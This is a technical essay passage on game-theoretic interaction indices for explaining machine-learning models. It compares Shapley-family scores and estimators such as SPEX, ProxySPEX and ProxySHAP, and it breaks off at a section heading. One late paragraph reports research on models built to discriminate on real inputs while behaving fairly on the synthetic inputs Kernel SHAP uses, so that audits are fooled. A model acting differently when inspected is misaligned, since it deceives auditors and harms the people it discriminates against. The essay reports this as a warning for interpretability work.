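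The Banzhaf index has its own consistency property, called 2-efficiency. If two contributors merge into one, the merged contributor's score is the sum of their separate scores. For example, when two of the four keyholders merge, each of the three remaining contributors has a Banzhaf value of 1/4, so the merged keyholder's value equals the sum of the two original values of 1/8. Shapley values lack this property, since the merged keyholder would get 1/3 instead of 1/2, the sum of the two original Shapley values.

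Averaging can also hide interactions, because positive and negative values cancel. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a vote in which the outcome is 1 if a majority is present. With three voters, a pair's discrete derivative is 1 when the third voter is absent, because the two form a majority that neither has alone. It is −1 when the third voter is present, because either of them is then enough to complete a majority. The Shapley interaction index averages these values to zero for every pair, even though no voter can produce the outcome alone. It gives the group of three a score of −2.

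### Why the usual axioms allow many answers

For individual scores, only the Shapley value satisfies the four usual axioms, because they determine every contributor's score in each unanimity game, where the value is 1 if all members of a given group are present and 0 otherwise. As Sarpong and Commey note, contributors outside the group must get zero, and its members must share the total of 1 equally.

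The same argument fails once pairs have scores too. In the safe game, symmetry requires every individual to have the same score $a$ and every pair to have the same score $b$. Efficiency then requires

$$4a + 6b = 1$$

This single equation has two unknowns, so it has infinitely many solutions. One keeps the Shapley values and sets all pairs to zero ($a = 1/4$, $b = 0$). A unique index requires another condition, and researchers have added different ones.

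### Three indices that sum to the total

Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, start with the Shapley interaction index and correct its individual scores. The result is a family called n-Shapley values, where the "n" in the name is the order of the explanation and not the number of contributors. At order one, they are the Shapley values. At order two, each pair keeps its Shapley interaction score and each individual gives up half of the scores of its pairs:

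$$\phi_i^{(2)} = \phi_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i} I_{ij}$$

At higher orders, each group of the largest size gets its Shapley interaction score, and each smaller group's score changes by a fixed multiple of the new scores of the groups that contain it. The multipliers are the Bernoulli numbers, which after the first term run −1/2, 1/6, 0, −1/30 and so on. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that they keep the total equal to $v(N)$. When the order reaches the number of contributors, the scores are the Harsanyi dividends. For the safe at order 2, each pair gets 1/3 and each individual gets 1/4 − (3 × 1/3)/2 = −1/4.

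Dhamdhere and colleagues instead designed the Shapley-Taylor index so that effects of large groups would not leak into the scores of small ones. Their extra condition, the interaction distribution axiom, concerns unanimity games. It requires every smaller group within the unanimous group to get zero if its size is below the order of the explanation. Scores below the top order are then simply dividends, so in an explanation of order two, each individual's score is what it produces alone. Groups of the top size $k$ absorb everything else:

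$$I_S^{(k)} = \frac{k}{n}\sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{\Delta_S v(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}}, \qquad |S| = k$$

This index also uses a queue, but it doesn't fuse the pair. It takes the discrete derivative at the coalition of people who come before both members. In the safe game, this derivative is nonzero only when the pair's members are the last two of the four people, which happens in one-sixth of the orders. Each pair therefore gets 1/6, and each individual gets 0.

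Tsai and colleagues begin with prediction. Adding the scores of every individual and pair inside a coalition gives an estimate of its outcome, and their Faith-Shap index chooses the scores that make such estimates as accurate as possible. For an explanation of order $k$, it minimizes

$$\sum_{S} \mu(S)\Bigl(v(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \le k} E_T\Bigr)^2, \qquad \mu(S) \propto \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

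where $E_T$ is the score of group $T$. The estimates must be exact for the empty coalition and for the full one, which guarantees efficiency. These are the weights that produce Shapley values when only individuals have scores. Tsai and colleagues prove that, among indices defined by a weighted fit of this kind, only Faith-Shap satisfies all four of the usual axioms. For the safe, it gives −1/5 to each individual and 3/10 to each pair.

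| Index | Each individual | Each pair | Sum of all ten scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2 |
| n-Shapley | −1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/5 | 3/10 | 1 |

The last three indices satisfy efficiency. The n-Shapley values, for example, sum to 4 × (−1/4) + 6 × 1/3 = 1. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) prove in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* that under all three, an individual's score plus half the total score of the pairs that include it equals its Shapley value. The Faith-Shap scores satisfy this, since −1/5 + (3 × 3/10)/2 = 1/4.

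Tsai and colleagues consider the recursive and interaction distribution axioms less natural than the four standard ones. But requiring an index to be a least-squares fit is also an extra condition, and someone who isn't trying to predict the outcomes of coalitions has little reason to accept it.

### Negative scores where nobody does harm

Two of the indices give every keyholder a negative score, although no keyholder ever lowers the outcome. A reader who took a score of −1/4 to mean "harmful" might remove that keyholder, and the safe would then not open.

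The negative scores appear because the true effect belongs to all four people together, and an explanation of order two has no place for it. The index has to imitate it with individuals and pairs. In this game everybody is interchangeable, so the estimate for a coalition depends only on its size $s$. It is $as + b\,s(s-1)/2$, a parabola. The real outcome stays at 0 for sizes zero to three and then jumps to 1. A parabola that starts at 0, ends at 1 and stays fairly close to 0 in between has to dip below zero first, which requires a negative $a$. The table shows the estimates for each coalition size:

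| People present | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| n-Shapley | −1/4 | −1/6 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/5 | −1/10 | 3/10 | 1 |

Over all 16 coalitions, weighted equally, the average squared error is 0.036 for Faith-Shap, 0.042 for n-Shapley values and 0.073 for Shapley-Taylor. All three are far more accurate than adding up plain Shapley values, which gives an error of 0.25, but Shapley-Taylor is less accurate than always guessing the mean outcome, which gives 0.059. If we drop the efficiency requirement and choose the best fit for equally weighted coalitions, the error falls to 0.020. This fit, which Tsai and colleagues call Faith-Banzhaf, explains two thirds of the variance in this game, compared with 4/15 for the best fit without pairs.

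The estimated loss from removing one person from the full group is that person's own score plus the scores of all pairs that include them. This estimate is 3/4 under n-Shapley values, 1/2 under Shapley-Taylor and 7/10 under Faith-Shap, while the true loss is 1. The person's own score alone isn't an estimate of this loss under any of the three.

Scores can also change sign when the analyst chooses a different order. For the safe, n-Shapley values of order three are 0 for each individual, −1/6 for each pair and 1/2 for each group of three. The game is the same as at order two, where each pair scored 1/3. At order four, the group of four gets 1 and every other score is zero. So analysts should always state the order of the explanation when they report a pair's score.

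### The argument over Shapley-Taylor

Tsai and colleagues object that the Shapley-Taylor index favours groups of the largest size it scores and bases the scores of smaller groups on too little information. A smaller group's score depends only on what that group and its subsets produce with nobody else present.

Tsai and colleagues illustrate this with 11 people working on a task. One person alone produces nothing. A group of two or more produces 1 unit per person, minus a penalty $p$ for each pair, because any two people may fail to cooperate. They think a sensible explanation would give each person about 1 and each pair about $-p$. With $p = 0.1$, Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0 and each pair +0.1, which suggests that people help each other, although each pair carries a penalty. With $p = 0.2$, the penalties exactly cancel the output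 of the full group, and every Shapley-Taylor score is zero even though a group of five produces 3 units.

In a second example, a family of 11 earns money from wind turbines and already owns one. The first member to take part earns 3 units with the existing turbine, and later members must build new ones at a falling cost per turbine. Shapley-Taylor gives each member 3 and each pair −0.29. Faith-Shap gives 1.20 and 0.07, and its positive pair value matches the falling cost. But Shapley-Taylor's 3 is also correct as a measure of what any member would earn alone.

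Defenders of Shapley-Taylor can make the same reply about the 11 workers. A person working alone produces nothing, and the index was designed to show exactly that. Dhamdhere and colleagues accept that top-order scores mix effects of different sizes, and note that raising the order reduces the mixing but makes the explanation longer. Baniecki and colleagues also consider it an advantage that the index separates pure individual effects from interactions.

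In defense of Shapley-Taylor, Dhamdhere and colleagues use the model $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + c\,x_1x_2x_3$, where each feature is present (1) or absent (0). They expect each feature to get 1 and each pair to get $c/3$, as they do under Shapley-Taylor. n-Shapley values of order two give each pair $c/2$ and each feature $1 - c/6$, which is negative when $c > 6$. (Their paper prints $1 - c/3$, but the scores would then not sum to the model's output of $3 + c$.) Faith-Shap gives the same scores as n-Shapley values here. In the vote with three voters, both give each voter 1/3 and each pair 0, as if the voters acted independently. Shapley-Taylor gives each voter 0 and each pair 1/3, which at least shows that no voter can win alone.

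The workers example still shows a practical weakness of Shapley-Taylor: changing the output of single-person coalitions, which are only 11 of the 2,048, changes every score, even for an analyst who only cares about large groups. If people working alone produced 1 unit each instead of nothing, the index would give exactly 1 and $-p$. This can matter a lot in machine learning, where a coalition with one feature present and all the others masked may be unlike anything in the model's training data. But an analyst who wants to know what a contributor does alone needs those small coalitions, and Faith-Shap blends them with all the rest.

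The choice between these indices matters less if large groups have no joint effects. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give identical scores, equal to the dividends, when the model is a sum of functions of at most $k$ features each and the explanation has order $k$. This holds when the analyst averages out absent features with the marginal approach, or with the conditional approach if the features are independent. Disagreement between the indices is then a sign that the order is too low. In their experiments, the amount of interaction varied greatly between types of model, and a random forest that predicted people's income relied on interactions of very high order.

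### Shorter explanations through grouping

Raising the order until the indices agree can produce an explanation that is too long to read. A full list for $n$ contributors has $2^n$ entries, including one for the empty coalition. For 20 contributors, an explanation of order two has 210 scores, and a full list has more than a million.

A full list of interactions is too long to interpret even with ten features. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2024) reports 751 nonzero n-Shapley values for a single prediction of bicycle rentals. Temperature appeared in both strongly positive and strongly negative interactions, so its overall contribution was hard to determine.

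An alternative is to group contributors that interact and give each group a single score. *Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) divides the features so that no interactions remain between groups. For the model $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero, it gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and the group of $x_2$ and $x_3$ a score of 2. Shapley values would give each feature 1. Since the groups don't interact, a group's score is both what it produces alone and what the model loses when the group is removed.

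Their algorithm first checks whether one feature interacts with all the others taken together. If it does, the algorithm splits the others in half and checks each half, repeating this until it finds the individual features responsible. It adds them to the group and compares the larger group with the remaining features. The number of checks grows roughly as $n \log n$, so the method avoids checking every coalition. However, it needs a threshold for how large an interaction must be to count. Sivill and Flach found that the groups varied considerably with this threshold when they used the conditional approach to absent features.

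If everything interacts, the method returns one group with one score. Sivill and Flach consider this unhelpful as an explanation, although it does show that the model can't be split. For the safe, it is arguably the best summary available, because the outcome belongs to all four people together. But the group would also score 1 if any one key opened all the locks, so the score doesn't distinguish people who all need each other from people who can replace each other.

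Xu and colleagues report a second number that can make this distinction. Their method, iSHAP, subtracts the sum of what a group's members produce alone from the group's joint value. The result is −3 for four people with interchangeable keys, because they produce 1 together and 1 each alone. It is 1 for four people who are all necessary, because they produce 1 together and nothing alone.

iSHAP also accepts some error in return for smaller groups. It looks for the division of features into groups $S_1, S_2, \ldots$ that minimizes

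$$\Bigl(f(x) - \sum_i v(S_i)\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_i \frac{|S_i|\,(|S_i|-1)}{2}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the prediction, measured relative to the average prediction. The first term is the error from treating the groups as independent. The second penalizes every pair of features that share a group, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. To narrow the search, iSHAP samples coalitions and uses a statistical test to check whether each pair of features has an average interaction that differs from zero. It links the pairs for which the test finds a difference, and only considers groups whose members are connected through these links. Finally, it treats the chosen groups as players and calculates their Shapley values.

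Xu and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts the survival of hospital patients with Covid-19, trained on 1,540 cases. One patient was 55 years old and had hypertension and diabetes. Hypertension had an individual Shapley value of +7.1 percentage points for the predicted chance of survival, although it is a known risk factor. The full list of n-Shapley values had 2,516 entries, including +7.8 for age and hypertension together and −9.0 for age, hypertension, diabetes and race. iSHAP produced six groups. The group of age, hypertension and diabetes had the largest score, 28.8 points, of which 18.6 came from their interaction. Xu and colleagues interpret this to mean that the two diseases reduce the predicted chance of survival much less at 55 than among the older patients who make up most of the data.

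The iSHAP paper also tests how well explanations predict new cases. The test builds artificial cases by taking each feature at random from one of two real cases, then adds up the matching contributions from the two explanations and compares the sum with the model's actual output. On a credit dataset, iSHAP's short explanations accounted for about 90 percent of the variance, compared with 60 to 70 percent for Shapley values, n-Shapley values and LIME, a method that fits a simple model around one case.

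Grouping can also miss interactions. The statistical test uses average interactions, so positive and negative values can cancel. In the vote with three voters, a pair's interaction is 1 without the third voter and −1 with that voter. If the third voter is present in half of the sampled coalitions, the average is zero and iSHAP would leave all three voters separate. iSHAP also allows each feature to belong to only one group. In the model $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$, the second feature interacts separately with each of the others, so the analyst must either merge all three or split a pair that interacts. Xu and colleagues plan to allow overlapping groups.

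## Finding interactions without testing every combination

Exact interaction scores require measuring all $2^n$ coalitions of $n$ contributors. Scoring only small groups reduces the work, but the number of groups of size $d$ still grows as $n^d$. One hundred words form 4,950 pairs and more than 75 million groups of five. Each measurement might be a call to a language model, a new training run or a complete trial of a team of agents. Several methods avoid most of this work by assuming that interactions follow certain patterns.

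### Noise grows with the order

If a system gives different results each time it runs, we also have to repeat each measurement. A discrete derivative of order $k$ adds and subtracts the outcomes of $2^k$ coalitions. Suppose one run has variance $\sigma^2$ and we average $K$ independent runs for each coalition. Each average has variance $\sigma^2/K$, and the variances add up whether an outcome has a plus or a minus sign, so the total is

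$$\text{Var} = \frac{2^k \sigma^2}{K}$$

For a yes/no outcome with a success rate near 50 percent, $\sigma^2$ is about 1/4. With 100 runs per coalition, the standard error is 0.1 for a pair and 0.2 for a group of four. If a pair's synergy raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, the measured effect will typically be only one standard error from zero. A standard error of 0.1 requires 100 runs in total for a single contributor's marginal contribution, 400 for a pair, and 6,400 for a group of four (400 for each of 16 coalitions). Each contributor added to the group multiplies the total by four.

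These figures are for a discrete derivative at one coalition. An interaction index averages over many coalitions, which cancels some of the noise. A model that always gives the same output for the same input has no noise of this kind.

### Using every measurement for every score

The older sampling methods draw random orders of the contributors and need many new model calls to update all the scores once. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) uses each call to update the scores of every group. It does this by rewriting an interaction index as a weighted sum of the outcomes of all coalitions, with different weights for each group. For a pair, the weight is positive if the coalition contains both members or neither, and negative if it contains only one. The size of the weight depends on how many other contributors are present.

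SHAP-IQ measures the smallest and largest coalitions exactly and samples the rest. The estimates are correct on average, and the probability of an error larger than $\epsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/K$ for $K$ samples. Fumagalli and colleagues tested the method on film reviews of 14 words and images divided into 14 regions. It was more accurate than sampling random orders for the Shapley interaction and Shapley-Taylor indices. For Faith-Shap, a regression fit did better on the reviews but worse on a synthetic game with 30 contributors. The largest budget was $2^{14}$ calls, enough to test every coalition of 14 features, so the review and image tests show that the estimates improve quickly but not that the method works for long inputs.

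Sampling error makes interactions harder to estimate in longer inputs, especially interactions among larger groups. Thies and colleagues prove that, when every coalition size is equally likely to be sampled, the variance of a Shapley interaction estimate can grow as $n^{k-1}$ for groups of $k \geq 2$ among $n$ contributors. For individual Shapley values, their bound grows only as $\log n$. With 100 contributors, going from pairs to groups of three can therefore require about 100 times as many samples. Additive scores need far fewer samples, which is a good reason to use them when interactions are small.

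### The Fourier form

To search for interactions without scoring every group, we can write the value function in another way:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T), \qquad F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{S \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S)$$

This is the Fourier form, and the numbers $F(T)$ are its coefficients. The term for a group $T$ has a plus sign when an even number of its members are present and a minus sign when an odd number are. Suppose the outcome is 0 with neither contributor, 10 with only A, 20 with only B and 50 with both. The coefficients are then 20 for the empty set, −10 for A, −15 for B and 5 for the pair. With only A present, the formula gives 20 + 10 − 15 − 5 = 10, which matches the outcome for A alone.

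Other scores can be calculated from these coefficients. A contributor's Banzhaf value is −2 times its coefficient, so A gets 20 and B gets 30. The pair's interaction is four times its coefficient, or 20. The squared coefficients, excluding the empty set's, sum to the variance of the outcome over all coalitions. The squares are 100 for A, 225 for B and 25 for the pair. The best additive fit captures only the first two, so it explains 325/350 of the variance, or 93 percent.

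The Fourier form is also less sensitive to noise than Harsanyi dividends. A dividend adds and subtracts outcomes, so their errors accumulate, whereas a Fourier coefficient averages over all coalitions, so small errors stay small. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the Fourier form because noise had made an earlier algorithm based on dividends fail in practice.

### SPEX: searching for a few large coefficients

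SPEX (Spectral Explainer) assumes that only a few Fourier coefficients are large and that these belong to small groups. It explains a model's output for one input by masking parts of the input, for example by replacing words with a placeholder, and recording how the output changes. The choice of masks makes the search efficient:

1. SPEX starts with a set of 256 masks that follow a regular pattern. From the outputs, it calculates 256 totals, each of which is the sum of many Fourier coefficients. If few coefficients are large, many totals contain only one large coefficient.
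2. It repeats the set with some words switched from present to masked or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the switched words, so the sign changes reveal which words are in the group. Switching one word at a time would require $n$ repetitions. SPEX instead uses patterns from error-correcting codes, which need only about $5 \log_2 n$ repetitions and can tolerate some wrong signs.
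3. It subtracts each coefficient it has found from the other totals that contain it. This leaves more totals with only one large coefficient, and the search continues until it finds no more.

SPEX uses three such sets of masks. For 100 features, it needs about 20,000 model calls to find interactions of up to five features. With the same settings, it needs only about 1.5 times as many for 1,000 features.

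Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets. They measured faithfulness, the share of variance in the model's output under new random masks that an explanation predicts. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20 percent more faithful than methods that score features separately. In one of the datasets, HotpotQA, answering a question requires facts from several Wikipedia articles, and human annotators marked the necessary sentences. SPEX's interactions matched those sentences better than other indices did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that the annotations were a flat list of sentences, so a match doesn't confirm that the model combined them in the way SPEX reports.

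One case study tested an interaction directly. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model still answered wrongly 92 percent of the time. SHAP, which scores words separately, attributed the error mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found an interaction among four words, namely both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to random masks, although it comes from only one prompt.

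### ProxySPEX: fitting trees to masked outputs

Twenty thousand calls are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by using another pattern, hierarchy. If a group of three words has a large coefficient, the pairs and single words inside it usually do too.

Hierarchy was measured by running SPEX on 20 examples each from a film-review task and an image-captioning task until it explained more than 90 percent of the variance. The largest coefficients were then listed. For each group on the list, an average of more than 80 percent of the subsets with one member fewer were also listed. This somewhat overstates hierarchy, because a single word's only smaller subset is the empty set, which is nearly always on the list. A stricter measure, which counts a group only if all its subsets are listed, fell as the list grew but still favoured hierarchy.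 Both tasks used fairly small models, so the result may not hold for the largest language models.

ProxySPEX works in four steps:

1. It draws random masks and records the model's output for each.
2. It trains gradient boosted trees to predict the output from the mask. These are many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones.
3. It calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough in the film-review and captioning tasks.
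4. It can then adjust the coefficients with a regression on the same data, if this improves predictions for held-out masks.

A tree that splits first on whether A is present and then on whether B is shows how the third step works. In the branch without A, the outcomes are 0 and 20, which give coefficients of 10 for the empty set and −10 for B. In the branch with A, the outcomes are 10 and 50, which give 30 and −20. Averaging the two branches gives 20 for the empty set and −15 for B. Half the difference between them gives −10 for A and 5 for the pair. The calculation needs no further calls to the original model.

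Decision trees are well suited to finding hierarchical interactions because training adds one split at a time, choosing the split that reduces the error most. If A matters on its own, the tree is likely to split on A first, and later splits can then capture how B's effect differs between the two branches.

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on four datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Contributors | Number per example |
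|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Judge whether a film review is positive | Words | 256–512 |
| HotpotQA | Answer a question from several articles | Sentences | 64–128 |
| DROP | Answer a question by counting, adding or sorting facts in a passage | Words | 256–512 |
| MS-COCO | Match an image to its caption | Image patches and words | 60–85 |

The additive baseline for ProxySPEX was LASSO, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. Plain SHAP values would have been a weaker baseline, since Kang and colleagues had found that predictions from SHAP values can be less accurate than always predicting the average output. ProxySPEX was roughly 15 to 25 percent more faithful than LASSO on average, and it kept improving as the number of masks increased, whereas LASSO stopped improving. ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls, but total time fell by less,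 about threefold for film reviews and fivefold for captions.

The faithfulness test removes about half of the input each time, so a higher score means better predictions for heavily masked inputs. Measuring how well an explanation predicts the effect of changing one word requires a different test. In a second experiment, Butler and colleagues used each explanation to choose a fixed number of features to remove, aiming to change the output as much as possible. Removing the features that ProxySPEX chose changed the output over 20 percent more than removing those that LASSO chose.

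### Two case studies: training images and attention heads

The same method can score training examples. Butler and colleagues applied it to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training. They used results from 300,000 models that other researchers had already trained, each on a random half of the training images. For each of 60 test images, the outcome was a model's output for the correct class minus its highest output for a wrong class.

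ProxySPEX found redundancy among training images that looked alike, and synergy among images from different classes that together helped the model draw a decision boundary. In one example, training images of a sports car, a yellow truck and a red delivery vehicle jointly affected the classification of a car. These examples are plausible but rest mostly on visual inspection. Butler and colleagues warn that their rule for choosing synergies is only a heuristic, and that one pair it chose consists of redundant bird images. The analysis is also impractical for most models, since few people can train one 300,000 times.

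The other case study looked at attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text. Butler and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers of 32 heads each. They studied three groups of three layers, at the beginning, middle and end of the model, so each group had 96 heads. For each group, they switched off a random subset of heads 5,000 times and measured accuracy on 120 high-school history questions. They then used the fitted scores to decide which heads to keep, and tested the reduced models on the other 111 questions.

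At every pruning level tested, models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate than those pruned with LASSO and the best of 5,000 randomly chosen subsets. Pruning sometimes improved accuracy over the full model. The heads' effects were mostly additive in the early layers. Interactions mattered more in the later layers, especially between heads in the same layer. With only 111 test questions, each answer changes accuracy by almost a percentage point, so small differences between the methods mean little.

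Additive scores did just as well in a related task. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that Llama-3.1-8B needs for mathematics. They switched off random sets of heads and fitted a LASSO, treating interactions as noise. Switching off the top five heads from each method reduced accuracy as follows:

| Method | Heads searched | Model evaluations | Drop on word problems | Drop on arithmetic |
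|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX | 96 | 500 | 41.9 points | 61.2 points |
| Additive LASSO | 1,024 | 300 | 41.1 points | 61.2 points |

The additive fit searched the whole model with fewer evaluations. ProxySPEX had only a tenth of the budget that Butler and colleagues gave it, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would do with more. But the additive result makes sense, because two heads accounted for most of the damage, and an additive fit can find contributors with large separate effects. Choosing a small set of heads to keep is different because those heads have to work together. Bair and colleagues found that the model performed poorly when they kept the mathematics heads and switched off most of the others.

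### When the assumptions fail

Some independent evidence supports the assumption that few interactions matter. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) measured interactions in language models and found that the vast majority were close to zero. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when many interactions matter.

Hierarchy is a stronger assumption, and boosted trees performed poorly when Butler and colleagues removed it in a simulation called Synthetic Peak. They chose ten random groups of five features and gave each group a random Fourier coefficient. All other coefficients were zero, including those of the smaller subsets. Boosted trees had beaten LASSO, random forests and neural networks in a simulation where every subset also had a coefficient.

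The trees fail here because each group's effect depends on whether an odd or even number of its five members are present. If we check only four of them, the fifth is equally likely to be present or absent, and the effect averages to zero. Training therefore has no useful first split. Even the best additive fit explains none of the variance. SPEX doesn't assume hierarchy, so this structure is less of a problem for it in principle. Users of ProxySPEX can guard against the failure by checking whether the trees predict the outputs for masks held out of training. If they don't, the interactions found in them may be a poor guide to the model.

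Large interacting groups cause a different problem. Suppose an outcome occurs only if ten particular contributors are all present. This game has one nonzero dividend but 1,024 nonzero Fourier coefficients, so whether it has "few interactions" depends on which we count. The Fourier coefficients are all the same size, so a search for a few large ones would fail. Random masks are also inefficient, because only one in 1,024 includes all ten contributors. Leave-one-out scores, although additive, would identify all ten with one measurement per contributor plus one with everyone present.

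### Estimators from 2026

ProxySPEX has two further weaknesses. A tree of depth $d$ can have up to $4^d$ Fourier coefficients, so the method must discard many of them. Even if it extracted the trees' interactions perfectly, they might differ from those of the original model. In 2026, Thies and colleagues addressed both problems with a method called ProxySHAP.

ProxySHAP also fits boosted trees, but it calculates Shapley or Banzhaf interactions directly from their leaves. A coalition reaches a leaf only if certain contributors are present and certain others are absent. This condition gives a simple formula for how much the leaf adds to each group's score. That amount is zero unless all the group's members appear on the path to the leaf. In most of the paper's tests, this calculation was between 2 and more than 10,000 times faster than going through Fourier coefficients.

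The second step corrects the trees' errors. The residual is the difference between the real outcomes and the trees' predictions. Because interaction indices are linear, the true score equals the trees' score plus the residual's score, which ProxySHAP estimates by sampling, much as SHAP-IQ does. The correction can make the estimate less accurate, since its variance grows with the interaction order. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 contributors, or when the number of sampled coalitions is much larger than $n^{k-1}$. For groups of three among 100 contributors, the second condition requires far more than 10,000 samples.

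Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP usually had lower errors than ProxySPEX, SHAP-IQ and a regression method called KernelSHAP-IQ, often by orders of magnitude. KernelSHAP-IQ had lower errors on some datasets with about 30 features and a large budget. The comparison favoured ProxySHAP in two ways. Many of the models being explained were themselves boosted trees, although ProxySHAP kept its advantage on other kinds of model. ProxySPEX also used the same default tree settings as ProxySHAP, whereas Butler and colleagues had tuned theirs.

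Modelling interactions can also improve individual scores. In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) fit a model with interaction terms to sampled coalitions, then divide each term equally among its members to estimate Shapley values. They prove that, with all pairs included, this gives exactly the same estimates as a common shortcut for Kernel SHAP. The shortcut fits an additive model but measures each sampled coalition together with its complement, the coalition of everybody else. The Fourier form suggests why this works. Shapley values depend only on the coefficients of groups with an odd number of members, and subtracting the complement's outcome cancels the coefficients of even-sized groups. Someone who wants only individual scores can therefore use the shortcut to keep pair interactions from distorting the estimates, without fitting those interactions.

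The best estimator depends on the game. In synthetic tests with strong interactions, *SurrogateSHAP* (2026), which estimates Shapley values from trees without limiting the number of interactions, was more accurate than ProxySPEX at 500 evaluations. ProxySPEX's accuracy also depended on the interaction order the user chose. But when the value function was purely additive, Kernel SHAP recovered the Shapley values with a relative error of about $10^{-14}$, and both tree-based methods were far less accurate.

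## Input features: when explanations of a prediction mislead

SHAP treats a single prediction as a game in which the players are the input features. With no features present, the outcome is the model's average prediction, $E[f(X)]$. With all $d$ features present, it is the prediction for the case in question, $f(x)$. The scores divide the difference between the two:

$$f(x) = E[f(X)] + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_d$$

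An example from Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, shows how much this division can hide. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict from age, sex and ticket class who survived the sinking of the Titanic. For a two-year-old boy in second class, the predicted chance of survival was 96.4 percent, about 56 percentage points above the average prediction. To trace these points, we can fix the boy's features one at a time and average the prediction over the features that are still open. Two of the six possible orders give these changes, in percentage points:

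| Order | Sex | Class | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, class, age | −19.0 | −6.6 | +81.2 |
| Sex, age, class | −19.0 | +48.0 | +26.6 |

Second class lowers the prediction if only the boy's sex is fixed, but raises it by 48 points once his age is fixed too. With sex fixed, the interaction between age and class is 81.2 − 26.6 = 54.6 points, nearly the whole difference to be explained. SHAP averages over all six orders of fixing the features and gives 41 points to age, 24 to class and −9 to sex. These scores add up to the right total, but a reader can't tell from them that age and class matter mostly in combination. LIME, which fits a simple model around the same case, gave all three features the opposite signs from SHAP.

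### Interactions in the model and correlations in the data

SHAP can average out the open features over the whole dataset (the marginal approach, which many papers call interventional) or only over cases that match the known features (the conditional approach). Measured relative to the average prediction, the two value functions are

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] - E[f(X)], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr] - E[f(X)]$$

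where $x_S$ holds the known values of the present features and $X_{\bar S}$ the random values of the absent ones. If the features are independent, the two functions are identical.

An example from Sivill and Flach shows what happens when they are not. The model is $f = X_1 + X_3$, and a third feature, $X_2$, causes $X_3$ and always equals it. Suppose every feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and $X_1$ is independent of the others. For the input (1, 1, 1), the prediction is 2 and the average is 1, so the scores have to divide 1:

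| Value function | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The model has no interactions, since it only adds. Under the conditional value function, however, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are redundant, because knowing either one reveals the other. They form an OR game and split the credit. (Sivill and Flach's text gives $X_2$ and $X_3$ higher scores than $X_1$, but under these assumptions each gets half as much.)

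The better choice depends on the user's purpose. A programmer who wants to know which inputs the model uses should prefer the interventional scores, which never credit a feature that the model doesn't use. An auditor looking for discrimination may prefer the conditional scores, because they can reveal that one feature is a proxy for another, as neighbourhood is for race in redlining. Someone who wants to change the outcome in the real world has a reason to credit $X_2$, since changing it also changes $X_3$.

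For this last purpose, Christopher Frye and colleagues proposed in 2019 to average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. In the example, $X_2$ then gets 1/2 and $X_3$ gets nothing. The scores depend heavily on what the analyst already knows about causes, which Kumar and colleagues consider a serious limitation.

Conditional averages don't always reveal proxies. Tree SHAP, an algorithm for models built from decision trees, can estimate conditional averages from the share of training examples that reach each branch. But the trees hold no information about features outside the model, so it won't reveal a proxy the model doesn't use.

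Interventional scores can be manipulated. According to Kumar and colleagues, Dylan Slack and colleagues (2020) built models that discriminated illegally on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP creates. The explanations made the models look fair. A false explanation can therefore come from the value function alone, before the scores divide any joint effect.

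### Equal scores for unequal effects

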